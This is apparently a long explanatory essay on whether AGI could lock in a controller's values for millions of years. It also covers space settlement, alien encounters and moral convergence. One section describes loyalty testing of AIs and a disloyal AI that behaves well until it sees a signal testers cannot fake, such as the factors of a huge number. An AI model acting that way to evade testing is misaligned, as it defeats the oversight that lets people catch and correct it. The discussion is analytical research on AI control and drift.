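Preserving a controller's values would also require AIs that keep acting on them. Even if engineers have solved alignment, an AI that is loyal today might not be loyal after a million years of work. But Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in needs only a fairly easy version of alignment, because AI of about human ability would be enough. A dominant institution could ban competing systems, so its own AIs could be slow and expensive, and engineers could take as long as they liked to understand how those AIs worked. Small mistakes might also be acceptable, since a ruler might prefer an AI that roughly shared his values to a long line of human successors who each passed them on imperfectly.

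The institution would then have to stop anyone from overthrowing it. At the extreme, it could assign one AI to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight computer chips that together could probably do at least as much computation as a human brain. Renting that many for each of eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After two decades at the slowest rate, the cost would be about $20 trillion a year, and AGI might have made the world far richer by then.

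Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a regime would need to go so far. It would have to prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving to settle space it did not control. It might safely let people say anything, because no speech would win over its soldiers. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about hacking, since an attack on a highly centralised world might do damage everywhere at once.

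### When learning changes the goal

Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but a correctly running program could still learn something that alters its goals. This is one possible cause of *value drift*, a change in the goals of a person, an AI or an institution that its earlier self would not have endorsed.

An AI that helps to run a civilisation has to keep learning. If its values are bound up with its habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, as human values seem to be, new experiences might sometimes change them. If engineers could instead store its goals in a separate file, learning would leave them unchanged, and preserving the file would be enough to preserve them.

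Goals also rely on concepts that may stop fitting the world. A constitution that gives each person one vote is clear until people can copy themselves. If the AI then lets every copy vote, someone has to decide whether it has betrayed the founders or applied their rule correctly to a new case.

Finnveden and colleagues would put such cases to fresh copies of the original judge, which have had no chance to drift. The copies would still need to learn how the world had changed before ruling, and the way they learned might sway them. So the institution would start many copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and let them argue. If the verdict depended on the order, the judges should see that something had gone wrong. A less informed copy could also question a better informed one, and raise the alarm if the better informed copy now wanted to break a rule that the founders meant never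 to be broken.

The institution could reset AIs that do routine work to a tested state after every task. Because it could not do this with a researcher that had to think about one subject for years, copies that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each of the researcher's designs. Testers would also put AIs through simulated crises and examine their internal workings. A disloyal AI might behave well until it saw something that testers could not fake, such as the factors of an enormous number, so the institution would place any AI under supervision as soon as such a signal appeared.

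If some argument kept making loyal AIs disloyal, the institution could build simple systems to recognise and block it. It could also stop all philosophy, or even all technological progress. Incoherent values might last for ever if nobody could examine them. But a civilisation that stopped inventing things too early might never leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable. And if the AIs had feelings that mattered morally, constantly resetting and testing them could be a moral catastrophe, though an unscrupulous ruler might not care.

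Finnveden and colleagues are fairly sure that an institution could preserve its information and defend itself against rivals and disasters. They are less sure about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but admit they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they think the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

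They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing altogether. That case has little to do with a civilisation that spreads to other star systems, which would have to keep solving new problems at least until it had settled everything it wanted. Drift in its values is hardest to rule out during that period.

Wei Dai objected to the forum post. He imagines a civilisation that has locked in the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds an argument for a new design that seems to produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but most of the civilisation's AIs accept it because they share a flaw in reasoning. The civilisation starts building something nobody ever wanted, even though every stored copy of its values remains perfect. A vote among copies of an AI would not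 help, because they would all make the same mistake.

In reply, Finnveden suggested having different people and AIs review important arguments under many different conditions. His best guess was that a competent civilisation that cared about getting things right would probably succeed. One that cared only about avoiding drift could keep nearly all its AIs on narrow tasks and let none of them do anything resembling philosophy, though he thought this was a bad idea. Dai doubted that such restrictions would work, since using new technology safely often requires answers to philosophical questions. Dai also thought that how much value lock-in would lose mattered more than whether it was possible, because a method that lost 99% of the universe's potential value would hardly be worth having.

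Crude values may be easier to preserve than thoughtful ones. A ruler who wanted statues of himself on every planet could ban philosophy and lose little that he cared about. But one who wanted to do whatever is truly best would have to keep thinking about what that is, and accept some risk of drift. Dai notes, however, that even a civilisation with a very specific goal could be misled about how to achieve it.

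### Immortal rulers and designed subjects

Values might also last because the people who hold them never die. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, such a regime could last indefinitely.

Finnveden and colleagues point out a weakness in this example in their discussion of brain emulations. People partly want things for themselves, so each copy would pursue its own happiness, and the copies could end up in conflict. A Politburo made up of copies of Stalin might be as dangerous to its chairman as Stalin was to his colleagues. Finnveden and colleagues expect that AIs designed for the purpose would be easier to keep loyal than copies of a human brain.

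Even mortal rulers could pass on their values much more accurately than parents do now. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs, and their designers will choose what those AIs want. A dictator could fill his realm with subjects who sincerely approved of him and were certain never to rebel, so he would need no secret police.

A democracy could entrench its opinions in this way too. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances more because older scientists die and younger ones replace them than because anyone changes their mind. If moral progress works similarly, a society that designs its successors to share its moral views will lose one of the main ways of finding out that it was wrong.

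People may also become able to rewrite their own beliefs and desires. A religious zealot might choose to make his beliefs immune to evidence, or a party member might prove his loyalty by making it permanent. Under social pressure, ordinary people might make themselves unable to consider an opinion that their neighbours find abhorrent. Some desires would give people a reason to keep them, such as a desire to obey a certain teacher and to go on having that desire.

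If people were free to design their children and edit their own minds, the values that lasted would be those of a whole society and might differ widely from those of the first controllers. The first controllers would still have much influence, because they could decide who could make such changes and within what limits.

### From possible to likely

*AGI and Lock-in* is almost entirely about what is possible. Finnveden and colleagues say that almost nobody may want to build an institution that they could not later change themselves. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill warned that locking in our best guesses today would risk making permanent mistakes that we can't yet see.

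One reason to expect lock-in anyway is that a civilisation has so many chances to enter it. If a society had a 0.1% chance each year of entering a permanently stable state, it would almost certainly do so within 10,000 years. Karnofsky similarly argues that an open society can always become a closed one later, while a few years under people who want lock-in might close it for good. But this argument only shows that somebody's values will eventually last, not that the first controllers' will. At 0.1% a year, lock-in would take a thousand years on average, and the first controllers' values might have disappeared by then.

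MacAskill gives reasons to expect it sooner. Rulers have often tried to crush competing beliefs, from Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars to Pol Pot's abolition of religion in Cambodia. People with better motives could be tempted to do the same. A liberal who could prevent fascists from ever taking power might think it reckless not to. And a ruler who no longer expected to die would have selfish reasons to secure the distant future.

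AGI might also make stability seem urgent. Finnveden and colleagues expect it to speed up invention and social change so much that people could live through many wars and transfers of power in a single year. Leaders who only wanted to survive to old age would have to make the world far more stable than it is now. Once they had set up the necessary surveillance and enforcement, they might need little extra effort to extend that stability by thousands of years. A very rich society would also find this easier to afford.

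A controller could start without a plan for a million years. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can probably hold power for 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, then use those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. If the periods keep doubling, twenty of them add up to about 10 million years.

Whether the regime lasts depends on how quickly it reduces the risk of losing power. Suppose the risk is 10% in each of twenty periods. The regime then has only a 12% chance of surviving them all. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves each period, the regime has about an 81% chance of never losing power. Doubling the length of each period is therefore not enough unless the risk per period also falls.

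MacAskill thinks escape velocity may already be possible. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AGI-enforced institutions on liberal principles, some values that the Founding Fathers wrote into its constitution could last indefinitely, even though the technology to lock them in didn't exist in the eighteenth century. He expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

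Lock-in need not fix every detail. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good to have institutions that could change only through approved methods, such as voting or moral reflection. Protecting those methods could require much the same mechanisms as protecting a dictator's wishes.

### Lock-in that nobody chose

Values might also stabilise without anyone trying to make them last. Finnveden and colleagues think this could happen if society reached technological maturity, people stopped dying, and engineers could easily align AI with any goal without making it less capable.

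*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines a more immediate kind of unplanned lock-in, when people and AI learn their opinions from one another. In its mathematical model, each person gathers evidence about an unknown quantity and tells an AI what they now believe. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion, so they count the same evidence twice. Then they tell the AI their new, more confident beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

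Whether the group reaches the truth depends on how much its members trust each other's evidence. If *N* − 1 people give the AI's evidence a fraction λ₂ of the weight it claims, and the AI gives theirs a fraction λ₁, the group gets stuck on a false belief whenever (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1. Below that threshold, everyone eventually finds the truth. With 100 people, the group gets stuck if both fractions are above a tenth.

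Qiu and colleagues also had a language model play 100 people with opinions on controversial topics and an authority they consulted. On one topic, opinions began in two camps and were almost identical after 200 rounds. Results from real conversations with ChatGPT were more mixed. The variety of ideas in users' messages fell suddenly and stayed lower after the release of some new versions of the underlying model, but in some cases it increased over time.

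This is weak evidence about the next million years. In the model, a false belief lasts forever because the levels of trust never change. Real people can check facts or lose confidence in a machine, and AI can learn from sources other than its users. But the double counting is a warning for anyone who relies on panels of AI judges, because judges that have learned from one another may agree confidently without much independent evidence.

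Developers could also entrench today's values just by failing to update their systems. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind modelled how norms change in a population that often uses AI. They warn that values could become locked in if alignment does not adapt as norms change. Unlike the institutions that Finnveden and colleagues imagine, though, these systems have nothing to stop a later generation from retraining them, so they are better evidence of how lock-in might begin than of how long it would last.

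### How far to trust the argument

Nobody has ever seen a civilisation settle into a permanent state. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, whose ball moves unpredictably and then comes to rest in a single slot. But we know that roulette balls stop because we have watched many of them, whereas we have only one history of civilisation to observe, and it is still changing.

William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, calls it contentious to claim that society is fairly malleable now, that people can shape the values of the future, and that history shows early flexibility giving way to rigidity. The argument that AGI could make values last could still hold without that historical pattern, since it relies on new technology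 to remove the old causes of change, but it would then have very little historical evidence to support it.

Karnofsky thinks lock-in is a real possibility, but lists it among the weakest points of his "most important century" series, which argues that advanced AI could make this century the most important one for humanity. He calls his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy", and says it was not based on a detailed technical report, only on some informal notes that Riedel later published as *Value lock-in notes* (2021). He is far from confident in his reasoning, but thinks most of what matters in the series would still hold if lock-in were impossible.

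Karnofsky also describes a future that stays free and unpredictable, perhaps because people deliberately prevented anyone from locking it in. The first controllers' other values might lose their influence, but their decision to keep the future open would have shaped everything that followed. He is least sure that technology would end competition between societies, since a government with complete control at home could still be attacked from outside.

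## Would expansion into space preserve the first controllers' values or replace them?

Settling other star systems could make a controller's values last, or it could put the settlers beyond anyone's control. If claiming a star system takes few resources but capturing one from its owners is hard, whoever claims the systems first may keep them for as long as the stars burn. But settlers thousands of light years from home can do as they please, and those who spread fastest may outnumber everyone else.

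### Packing for another galaxy

The case for preservation starts with how little a civilisation would have to send. Armstrong and Sandberg think 30 grams is a reasonable weight for a self-copying payload, which they call a replicator, because an acorn of about one gram can grow into a tree that makes more acorns.

Storing the founders' values would add almost nothing to a probe's mass. A gram of diamond made from two kinds of carbon atom could hold about 5 × 10^22 bits. A stored mind of one petabyte, with 37 copies of every bit to guard against errors, would weigh about six millionths of a gram. Every probe could therefore carry the founders' constitution and a full set of stored minds to act as judges and interpret it.

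Nearly all the rest of the probe is fuel for stopping. A launcher near the Sun can bring the probe up to speed, but the probe has to slow itself down at the other end. The fuel needed rises very steeply with speed, because a rocket has to carry the fuel it will burn later. With a fusion rocket, a probe that delivers 30 grams must weigh 20 kilograms at half the speed of light, 14 tons at 80%, and more than a billion tons at 99%. At 99%, only antimatter is practical.

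| Braking | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Probe mass | Probes per galaxy | Sun's output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tons | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 40 | 2.3 hours |

The fastest probes need so many spares because collisions with dust would destroy most of them. The times are calculated assuming that the collectors around the Sun turn a third of its light into usable energy and that the launchers waste half of that energy.

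Someone would have to build the collectors first. Armstrong and Sandberg propose taking Mercury apart for materials, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels. Each new collector would power more mining. They calculate that dismantling the planet would take 31 years, with most of it mined in the last four.

In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill uses these figures to argue that settlement could begin surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. He imagines small probes, each carrying an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base. If he is right, the people who controlled the first superintelligence might still be in charge when the probes left, and their regime would need to last only a few decades to decide what happened in other galaxies billions of years later.

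The energy figures are based on measured quantities and well-tested physics, but the 30-gram replicator is speculative. If replicators had to weigh 500 tons, even the quickest of the three options in the table would need more than 900 years of the Sun's output. Rivals would then have plenty of time to object or take over the launchers.

### Who would get the stars

Probes that arrive early secure a lasting claim only if later arrivals can't evict them. International relations scholars use the term *defence-dominance* for a condition in which holding territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it. MacAskill thinks star systems might plausibly be defence-dominant. If they stayed that way at technological maturity, whoever held a system at the start could hold it indefinitely. Owners might sell some systems or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the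 original one. This wouldn't require a single hegemon, because several powers could each keep their own territory for ever.

The rule for dividing the stars would then matter a great deal. MacAskill compares three possibilities, and each favours different people.

If each galaxy goes to whoever reaches it first, the group that is most powerful when settlement begins has an advantage, perhaps a larger one than most people would expect. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considers two groups that start from the same place and want the same galaxies. The richer group can send a probe of the same mass to every target on the other's list, make each one slightly faster, and win them all. A country with 51% of the launch energy could therefore end up with everything. The poorer group might concentrate on a few targets, but the richer one can do the same if it finds out, so secrecy would help the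 poorer group. A natural speed limit would also help it, for example if dust destroyed any faster probe, because both groups would then launch at the limit and luck would decide who arrived first.

This rule favours the first to arrive, who may not be the first to launch. Suppose a company launches probes at 80% of light speed and a government follows at 81%. If they are heading for a star ten light years away, the government has to launch within eight weeks of the company to arrive first. For a galaxy a billion light years away, it could launch 15 million years later and still arrive first, if we ignore the expansion of space. The first controllers of a superintelligence could take the nearest stars by launching early, but unless they stopped later launches, they might lose nearly everything else to someone with faster probes.

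An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Among the rich, it would favour those with linear values, who want each extra star as much as the last, since someone who only wanted a comfortable life would stop bidding after one or two. The founders of a successful AI company could turn a temporary fortune into a permanent one. The auctioneer would also need enough power to keep out anyone who hadn't paid.

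A planned division would favour whoever wrote the plan. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill lists questions the planners would face and says he has no good answers. Should every person get an equal share, and do digital people or future generations count? How many star systems should remain nature reserves? Should owners be allowed to create beings who suffer terribly? Even an equal division could end up much like an auction if people with no use for a galaxy sold theirs to the highest bidder.

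MacAskill expects that in practice the rule will probably be "seizers keepers", and he thinks it could waste almost all the value of the future. It could also create a hegemon before anyone left the solar system. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country that seized even a modest part of this could outgrow its rivals without fighting them. MacAskill would rather delay the question, but he suspects that governments will realise settlement is coming only a few years before it starts.

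### What the Outer Space Treaty forbids

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the main existing law, bars countries from appropriating outer space or any celestial body by claiming sovereignty, occupying it or using it. It also restricts weapons of mass destruction in space. *Moonsteading*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that the treaty's drafters wanted to prevent national land grabs and did not prohibit business. The Artemis Accords, a newer, non-binding set of principles led by the United States, treat resource extraction as compatible with the treaty.

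The post's forecast is that law will follow investment. Companies already have a widely accepted claim to what they extract. Governments might next tolerate zones where only one company may work, then long concessions, and eventually rights that a company can sell.

The distinction between owning a place and owning the material extracted from it makes sense for a mine on the Moon, but much less for machines that can take apart a whole planet, as Armstrong and Sandberg envisage for Mercury. A company that owned everything it extracted would own all of the planet's material. A government could then comply with the ban on national appropriation while a company it favoured took ownership of the solar system's material.

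MacAskill says it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty, and calls the current American position very permissive. The treaty also doesn't settle how countries should share other star systems, a question hardly anyone had reason to discuss in 1967. He suggests that new laws or treaties include a clause requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims anything there. Since few officials expect such travel soon, he thinks the clause might meet little resistance.

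A rule of this kind would have to be enforced before launch, because no court could recall a probe that had left at 80% of light speed, and only a faster probe could catch it. A hegemon could also ignore any treaty it no longer found convenient, so the treaty is more likely to influence a world with several strong powers than one with a single winner.

### Survival of the fastest

The argument that settlement would replace the founders' values comes mainly from the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models settlers as seeds that land at a star, build up a colony, and send out more seeds. Leaving aside fixed costs, the number of successful seeds from each colony is

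G = R / (C × A)

where *R* is the colony's resources when it launches, *C* is the cost of each seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it has to launch for one to survive the journey. A colony that launches sooner has less to spend. Faster seeds leave the colony sooner behind them, but they generally cost more and die more often. Of all the strategies in which each colony at least replaces itself, so that *G* is 1 or more, one achieves the highest average speed after counting both the waiting and the travelling. Settlers who use that strategy will be at the front. The others fall behind, and arrive to find the best stars taken.

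One kind of settler can come to dominate without anyone wanting it to. Suppose two kinds start in equal numbers, and in every generation settlers of one kind each claim 2% more new systems than settlers of the other. After three generations the faster kind will have 51.5% of the frontier, and after a thousand it will outnumber the other by about 400 million to one.

Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, describes how settlers at the leading edge of expansion might live. They spend almost nothing on luxuries, grow as fast as they can, ignore what will happen to a star system after their seeds have left, and launch missions so risky that on average only one seed per colony succeeds. A founder's religion or constitution would survive there only if observing it barely slowed the settlers down.

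Hanson assumes that settlers differ in their values and are free to act on them, that nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, that technology has almost stopped improving, and that the race lasts for many generations. He gives at least a 5% chance that these assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now.

The evidence from human frontiers is mixed. Hanson concedes that in recent times people living well behind a frontier have competed effectively with those on it. He thinks economies of scale made this possible, and he assumes that neighbouring star systems will have few such economies. The 1998 paper cites simulations in which selection affected interstellar settlers even over fairly small distances, but simulations can show only what follows from their rules.

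Even in Hanson's account, the hurried settlers at the front may not decide what most of the settled universe is like. A colony can stay competitive for a long time while leaving a few members behind. In the 2008 chapter, those members fill the abandoned system, spread to its neighbours and hold off invaders indefinitely. Their goals could be almost anything, because the race selects only weakly against leaving them there. Founders could therefore still determine what their descendants built, even after losing control of how they travelled. In the 1998 paper's bleaker model, very few settlers stay far behind the front, and those who do are desperate to leave. Hanson offers no observations to show which version is closer to the truth.

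### Do good values slow a probe down?

In 2012, Carl Shulman, who later worked on *AGI and Lock-in*, answered Hanson on his own blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. He imagines two civilisations that start spreading from neighbouring places at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives. The Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible.

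Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as fast as the Locusts, because they could behave like Locusts until they reached the furthest galaxies and build their happy societies afterwards. A probe already has to carry star charts and a library of engineering, so adding instructions for what to do at the end might slow it by only one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind and arrive about four days after the Locusts, and chance meteorite impacts would matter far more than that delay.

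Cosmic expansion limits how far anyone can go, so selection has only a limited time to amplify a difference that small. If space were endless, the difference would still decide the outcome. The number of generations could also be small. Armstrong and Sandberg find that two or three rounds of launches would be enough to reach every accessible star, since a probe that coasts to a distant galaxy needs no more fuel than one that coasts to a near one. In the invented example with a 2% advantage, three rounds barely changed the shares.

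Hanson assumes instead that no seed can reliably cross a million light years in one voyage, so settlers have to stop often and go through many generations. The disagreement is partly about engineering. Dust is much thicker inside galaxies than between them, so Armstrong and Sandberg accept that the long voyages might have to start from staging points outside the Milky Way. Astronomers have measured some of the relevant dust, but nobody has tested whether a machine would still work after coasting for a billion years.

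Competition might also favour making some stops. Sandberg reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light could travel 86% further if it stopped every billion years and then returned to its launch speed. These stops would add some generations, but far fewer than travelling from star to star.

A commenter who appears to be Hanson agreed under Shulman's post that a group which controlled much of the frontier at the start could control much of what was left at the end, if it was patient enough to compete as hard as everyone else first. He doubted that many would have the foresight and self-control to do this. The next commenter pointed out that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding it in a human.

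This depends on AIs being equally good at their work whatever their ultimate goals are. If they are, no set of values has much competitive advantage over another. Finnveden and colleagues connect this with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's idea of "decoupling deliberation from competition". At present, people who stop to think about what they want risk losing ground to people who don't. If they could leave the competing to capable AIs that would follow their eventual decision, they could take as long as they liked to decide.

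The decoupling would probably be incomplete, because equally capable AIs may still have different rules about what they are allowed to do. One of Shulman's readers asked whether the software that guided a probe might suffer, especially when the probe ran out of energy and failed. A civilisation that refused to launch such probes could lose the race to one that was willing to. So could people who refused to take inhabited planets apart, or who thought the other galaxies should remain wild. Shulman's argument is therefore much weaker for founders whose values limit how they may compete than for founders who care about what happens after the race.

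A delay is easier to make up for. Suppose one group waits a thousand years to think before sending probes to a galaxy a billion light years away, while its rival launches immediately. To catch up, the first group's probes need to be faster by only about a millionth of the speed of light. But if both groups can already reach some natural speed limit, the group that waited will arrive a thousand years after its rival.

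### One hegemon, many colonies

Hanson himself describes a situation in which selection would fail. If a strong central government lasted for a million years, and every settler had nearly the same personality and worked to keep neighbours and descendants the same, the government's preferences would control the settlement, including how fast it expanded.

Finnveden and colleagues think AGI makes something like this possible. Each expedition would carry the same goals and system for correcting errors, so even colonies that never heard from one another could all keep the original goals. They might develop different methods, but they could also carry a procedure, agreed before departure, for settling those differences if they ever met.

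The hegemon would have to stop anyone else from leaving for space before it did. A single unauthorised ship could found a rival civilisation, and the hegemon might miss one even if it watched every launch site on Earth for centuries. In a March 1998 message to Wei Dai, Hanson estimated that the cost of catching escapees grows roughly exponentially with their head start. He later added that a home civilisation with a fast-growing economy could overrun them with richer and more advanced ships, though this would become harder as growth slowed. Finnveden and colleagues think escape would stop being dangerous once the hegemon had sent out its own settlers and taken everything within reach. The hegemon therefore has a reason to settle space quickly, even if it is in no hurry to use what it finds.

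The centre could hardly govern distant colonies. An official 10,000 light years away who asked for instructions would wait 20,000 years for an answer, and one on the far side of the Milky Way would wait well over 100,000. A guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast argued that people will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate. The guest suggested that they might therefore want to decide on some things that should be true for all their descendants while they all still live on or near one planet.

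MacAskill and Shulman both mention another option, which is to build probes that wait for orders. A probe travelling at 80% of light speed would take 1.25 billion years to reach a galaxy a billion light years away, and a radio message would take one billion. People at home would therefore have 250 million years after launch to decide what the probe should build and still get a message there by the time it arrived. (These figures ignore the expansion of space, which would change them somewhat.) For a star 10,000 light years away, they would have 2,500 years.

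Sending probes that obey later messages would let the founders settle the universe before committing to a set of values, but someone else might end up sending those messages. If the government fell after 200 million years, its successor would control the transmitter and, through it, the machines in a billion galaxies. Founders who feared that could build their goals into the probes and program them to ignore all later messages, but then they would be unable to correct their own mistakes.

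Isolation would also change the effect of value drift. Suppose each galaxy's colony has an independent 1% chance of abandoning the founders' goals. On Earth, the same chance of drift would mean a 1% chance of losing everything. Across millions of galaxies, the founders would instead lose about 1% of the galaxies, as long as the colonies that abandoned those goals could not conquer their neighbours and had little empty space left to take. But the failures would not be independent if all the colonies shared a flaw in reasoning, as in Wei Dai's example.

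### Could anyone take a star system by force?

Much of the case for preservation depends on star systems being defensible, and there is little evidence that they are. Sandberg assumes that nobody can take a claimed system, and Hanson assumes that invaders would lose far more than they gained. MacAskill says only that systems could plausibly be defended. None of them compares weapons and defences in detail.

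Defenders may have an advantage, because an invader has to carry everything across light years of empty space, while the defender can use a whole star's energy. Sandberg adds that a defender able to convert matter into energy could threaten to destroy its own resources. If it carried out the threat, an invader who only wanted those resources would have made the voyage for nothing.

The threat would not deter a civilisation with motives other than gaining resources. Suppose that conquering one star system uses up the resources of 1,000. A civilisation with a million systems would never attack if it merely wanted more, but it could carry out hundreds of such conquests if it believed that its neighbours were heretics or were torturing people. So even if conquest always used more resources than it gained, borders would be stable only between civilisations that cared mainly about gaining resources.

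Destroying a star system may be much easier than capturing it. Hanson thinks long-distance weapons could be practical even if invasion is not, and that settlers might respond by hiding. A civilisation that could destroy its neighbours' systems might be able to dictate how those neighbours lived without occupying any territory. The first allocation of stars would then formally remain in place, but the values of whoever made the most credible threats would replace those of the owners.

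New colonies are also much weaker than old ones. The defenders Hanson describes have had time to build at least a moderately developed economy. A 30-gram replicator that has just landed has no such economy, and a second probe arriving a month later might overwhelm it. Claims would probably become secure only some time after arrival, which again favours whoever can send the most probes.

We can't tell from history whether defenders or attackers would have the advantage. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways round them. At technological maturity there would be no new inventions to reverse an advantage, so whichever side had it would keep it. That could be the attackers, if the last important inventions favoured them.

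A reader of Shulman's blog raised a related worry, that settlers might have to devote nearly all their resources to attack and defence to survive. Someone replied in the comments that the great distances between stars make this less likely, but accepted that military needs could spoil very long plans, such as saving a star's energy for trillions of years until the universe is colder and computers can do more with it. Owners who felt unsafe could use up their resources quickly instead. A founder with linear values might then lose much of what the stars could have provided.

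A single hegemon avoids most of these problems, because all the neighbouring systems have the same goals. Defence matters far more if several powers leave Earth at about the same time.

### Meeting somebody else

Even a perfectly loyal civilisation with no human rivals could meet aliens. Finnveden and colleagues claim that a dominant institution could not be overthrown, but they treat aliens as the main exception, since aliens might already be more powerful when the two sides met. MacAskill estimates a chance of around 50% that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if life on Earth died out.

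We have seen no sign of alien civilisations, which is some evidence that they are rare or distant. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a civilisation could have reached us from any of about 2.6 million galaxies if it set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light, or from any of 388 million if it set out five billion years ago at 99% of light speed. Either no civilisation from those galaxies reached us, or any that did left nothing here that we recognise.

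Robin Hanson and three colleagues describe a more crowded universe in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They assume that life has to pass through several very unlikely steps before it produces a civilisation. If so, most civilisations should appear long after ours, on planets around small stars that burn for trillions of years. They explain our early arrival by supposing that expanding aliens will soon fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers. They estimate that such aliens already control 40–50% of its volume. We wouldn't see them yet if they were expanding almost as fast as the light that would reveal them.

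On their estimates, we could meet these aliens in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and each expanding civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even the highest figure is less than 1% of the 4.13 billion galaxies that probes travelling at 99% of light speed could otherwise reach. The estimates depend heavily on the timing of events on a single planet, and on the premise that our early appearance needs explaining. Someone who thinks our early appearance was luck, or that small stars rarely have habitable planets, has little reason to accept the estimates.

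If the model is roughly right, the founders' values would spread only as far as the border with alien territory. How long they lasted inside that border would depend on whether star systems can be defended against an opponent that nobody on Earth could have studied. Even a lone hegemon would be in a race, because aliens would claim whatever it had not yet reached.

That race would be slow. Suppose two civilisations are expanding towards each other at nearly the speed of light, and ours waits an extra million years before setting out. The border between them moves half a million light years closer to us. If it would otherwise have been 500 million light years away in every direction, we lose about 0.3% of the volume. A hegemon with no human rivals could therefore spend a very long time reconsidering what it wanted without losing much, even if aliens were expanding towards it.

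## Would rival controllers come to agree if they reflected for long enough?

If every possible hegemon used that time to reflect, they might all end up wanting the same things. People who expect this usually think either that there are moral truths, which superintelligent advisers could help any ruler find, or that humans have so much in common that any of them would come to want roughly the same things after enough clear thought.

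### Moral truths and shared wishes

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Philosophers have argued about ethics for millennia without settling much, perhaps because people are bad at it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. AI advisers might be far better at ethics. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect AI thinking to become so abundant that each person could run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years and starting from different assumptions.

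Better information would also end some disputes that seem moral but are about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia because they expect different consequences, and an adviser who could predict the consequences might settle their disagreement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known proposal that relies on shared human wishes. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) tried to describe the goal that a safe superintelligence should have. According to the entry of the same name on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, the AI would go beyond people's instructions and predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and "had grown up farther together". It would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and act on the wishes that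 converged.

Suppose villagers want a dam because they believe it will prevent floods. If the dam would actually cause floods, the AI would predict that better-informed villagers would oppose it, and would not build it. A disagreement between a devout villager and an atheist is harder to resolve. The AI would have to predict what both would want if they had grown up together for much longer than anyone ever has, and it would act only where they would agree.

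This procedure takes everybody's wishes into account, so it would be the same whether an American president or a Chinese general secretary started it. Starting from one decent ruler's wishes might even lead to a similar result, if that ruler wanted other people's wishes to count and needed only a few stars for himself. But somebody has to choose to run the procedure, and it doesn't specify what to do where people's wishes diverge. If they diverge on what to do with most of the galaxies, it leaves most of the future undecided.

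### What present agreement is worth

Nearly everyone already values health, wealth and freedom. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is weak evidence of deeper agreement, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both vote for a hospital. If they had all the hospitals they could use, the first might want to create minds that feel uniform bliss and have hardly any desires to satisfy, and the second would see little point in creating them.

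A contributor to the 2026 *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum gives a similar example. Some people think a great future must keep recognisably human values, while others think it must be radically different from humanity today. Both groups want to prevent an AI catastrophe, so they can work together now, but they may disagree profoundly about what should follow.

People also have practical reasons to agree with their neighbours. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the American government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890, its president received a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A hegemon would not face that kind of pressure.

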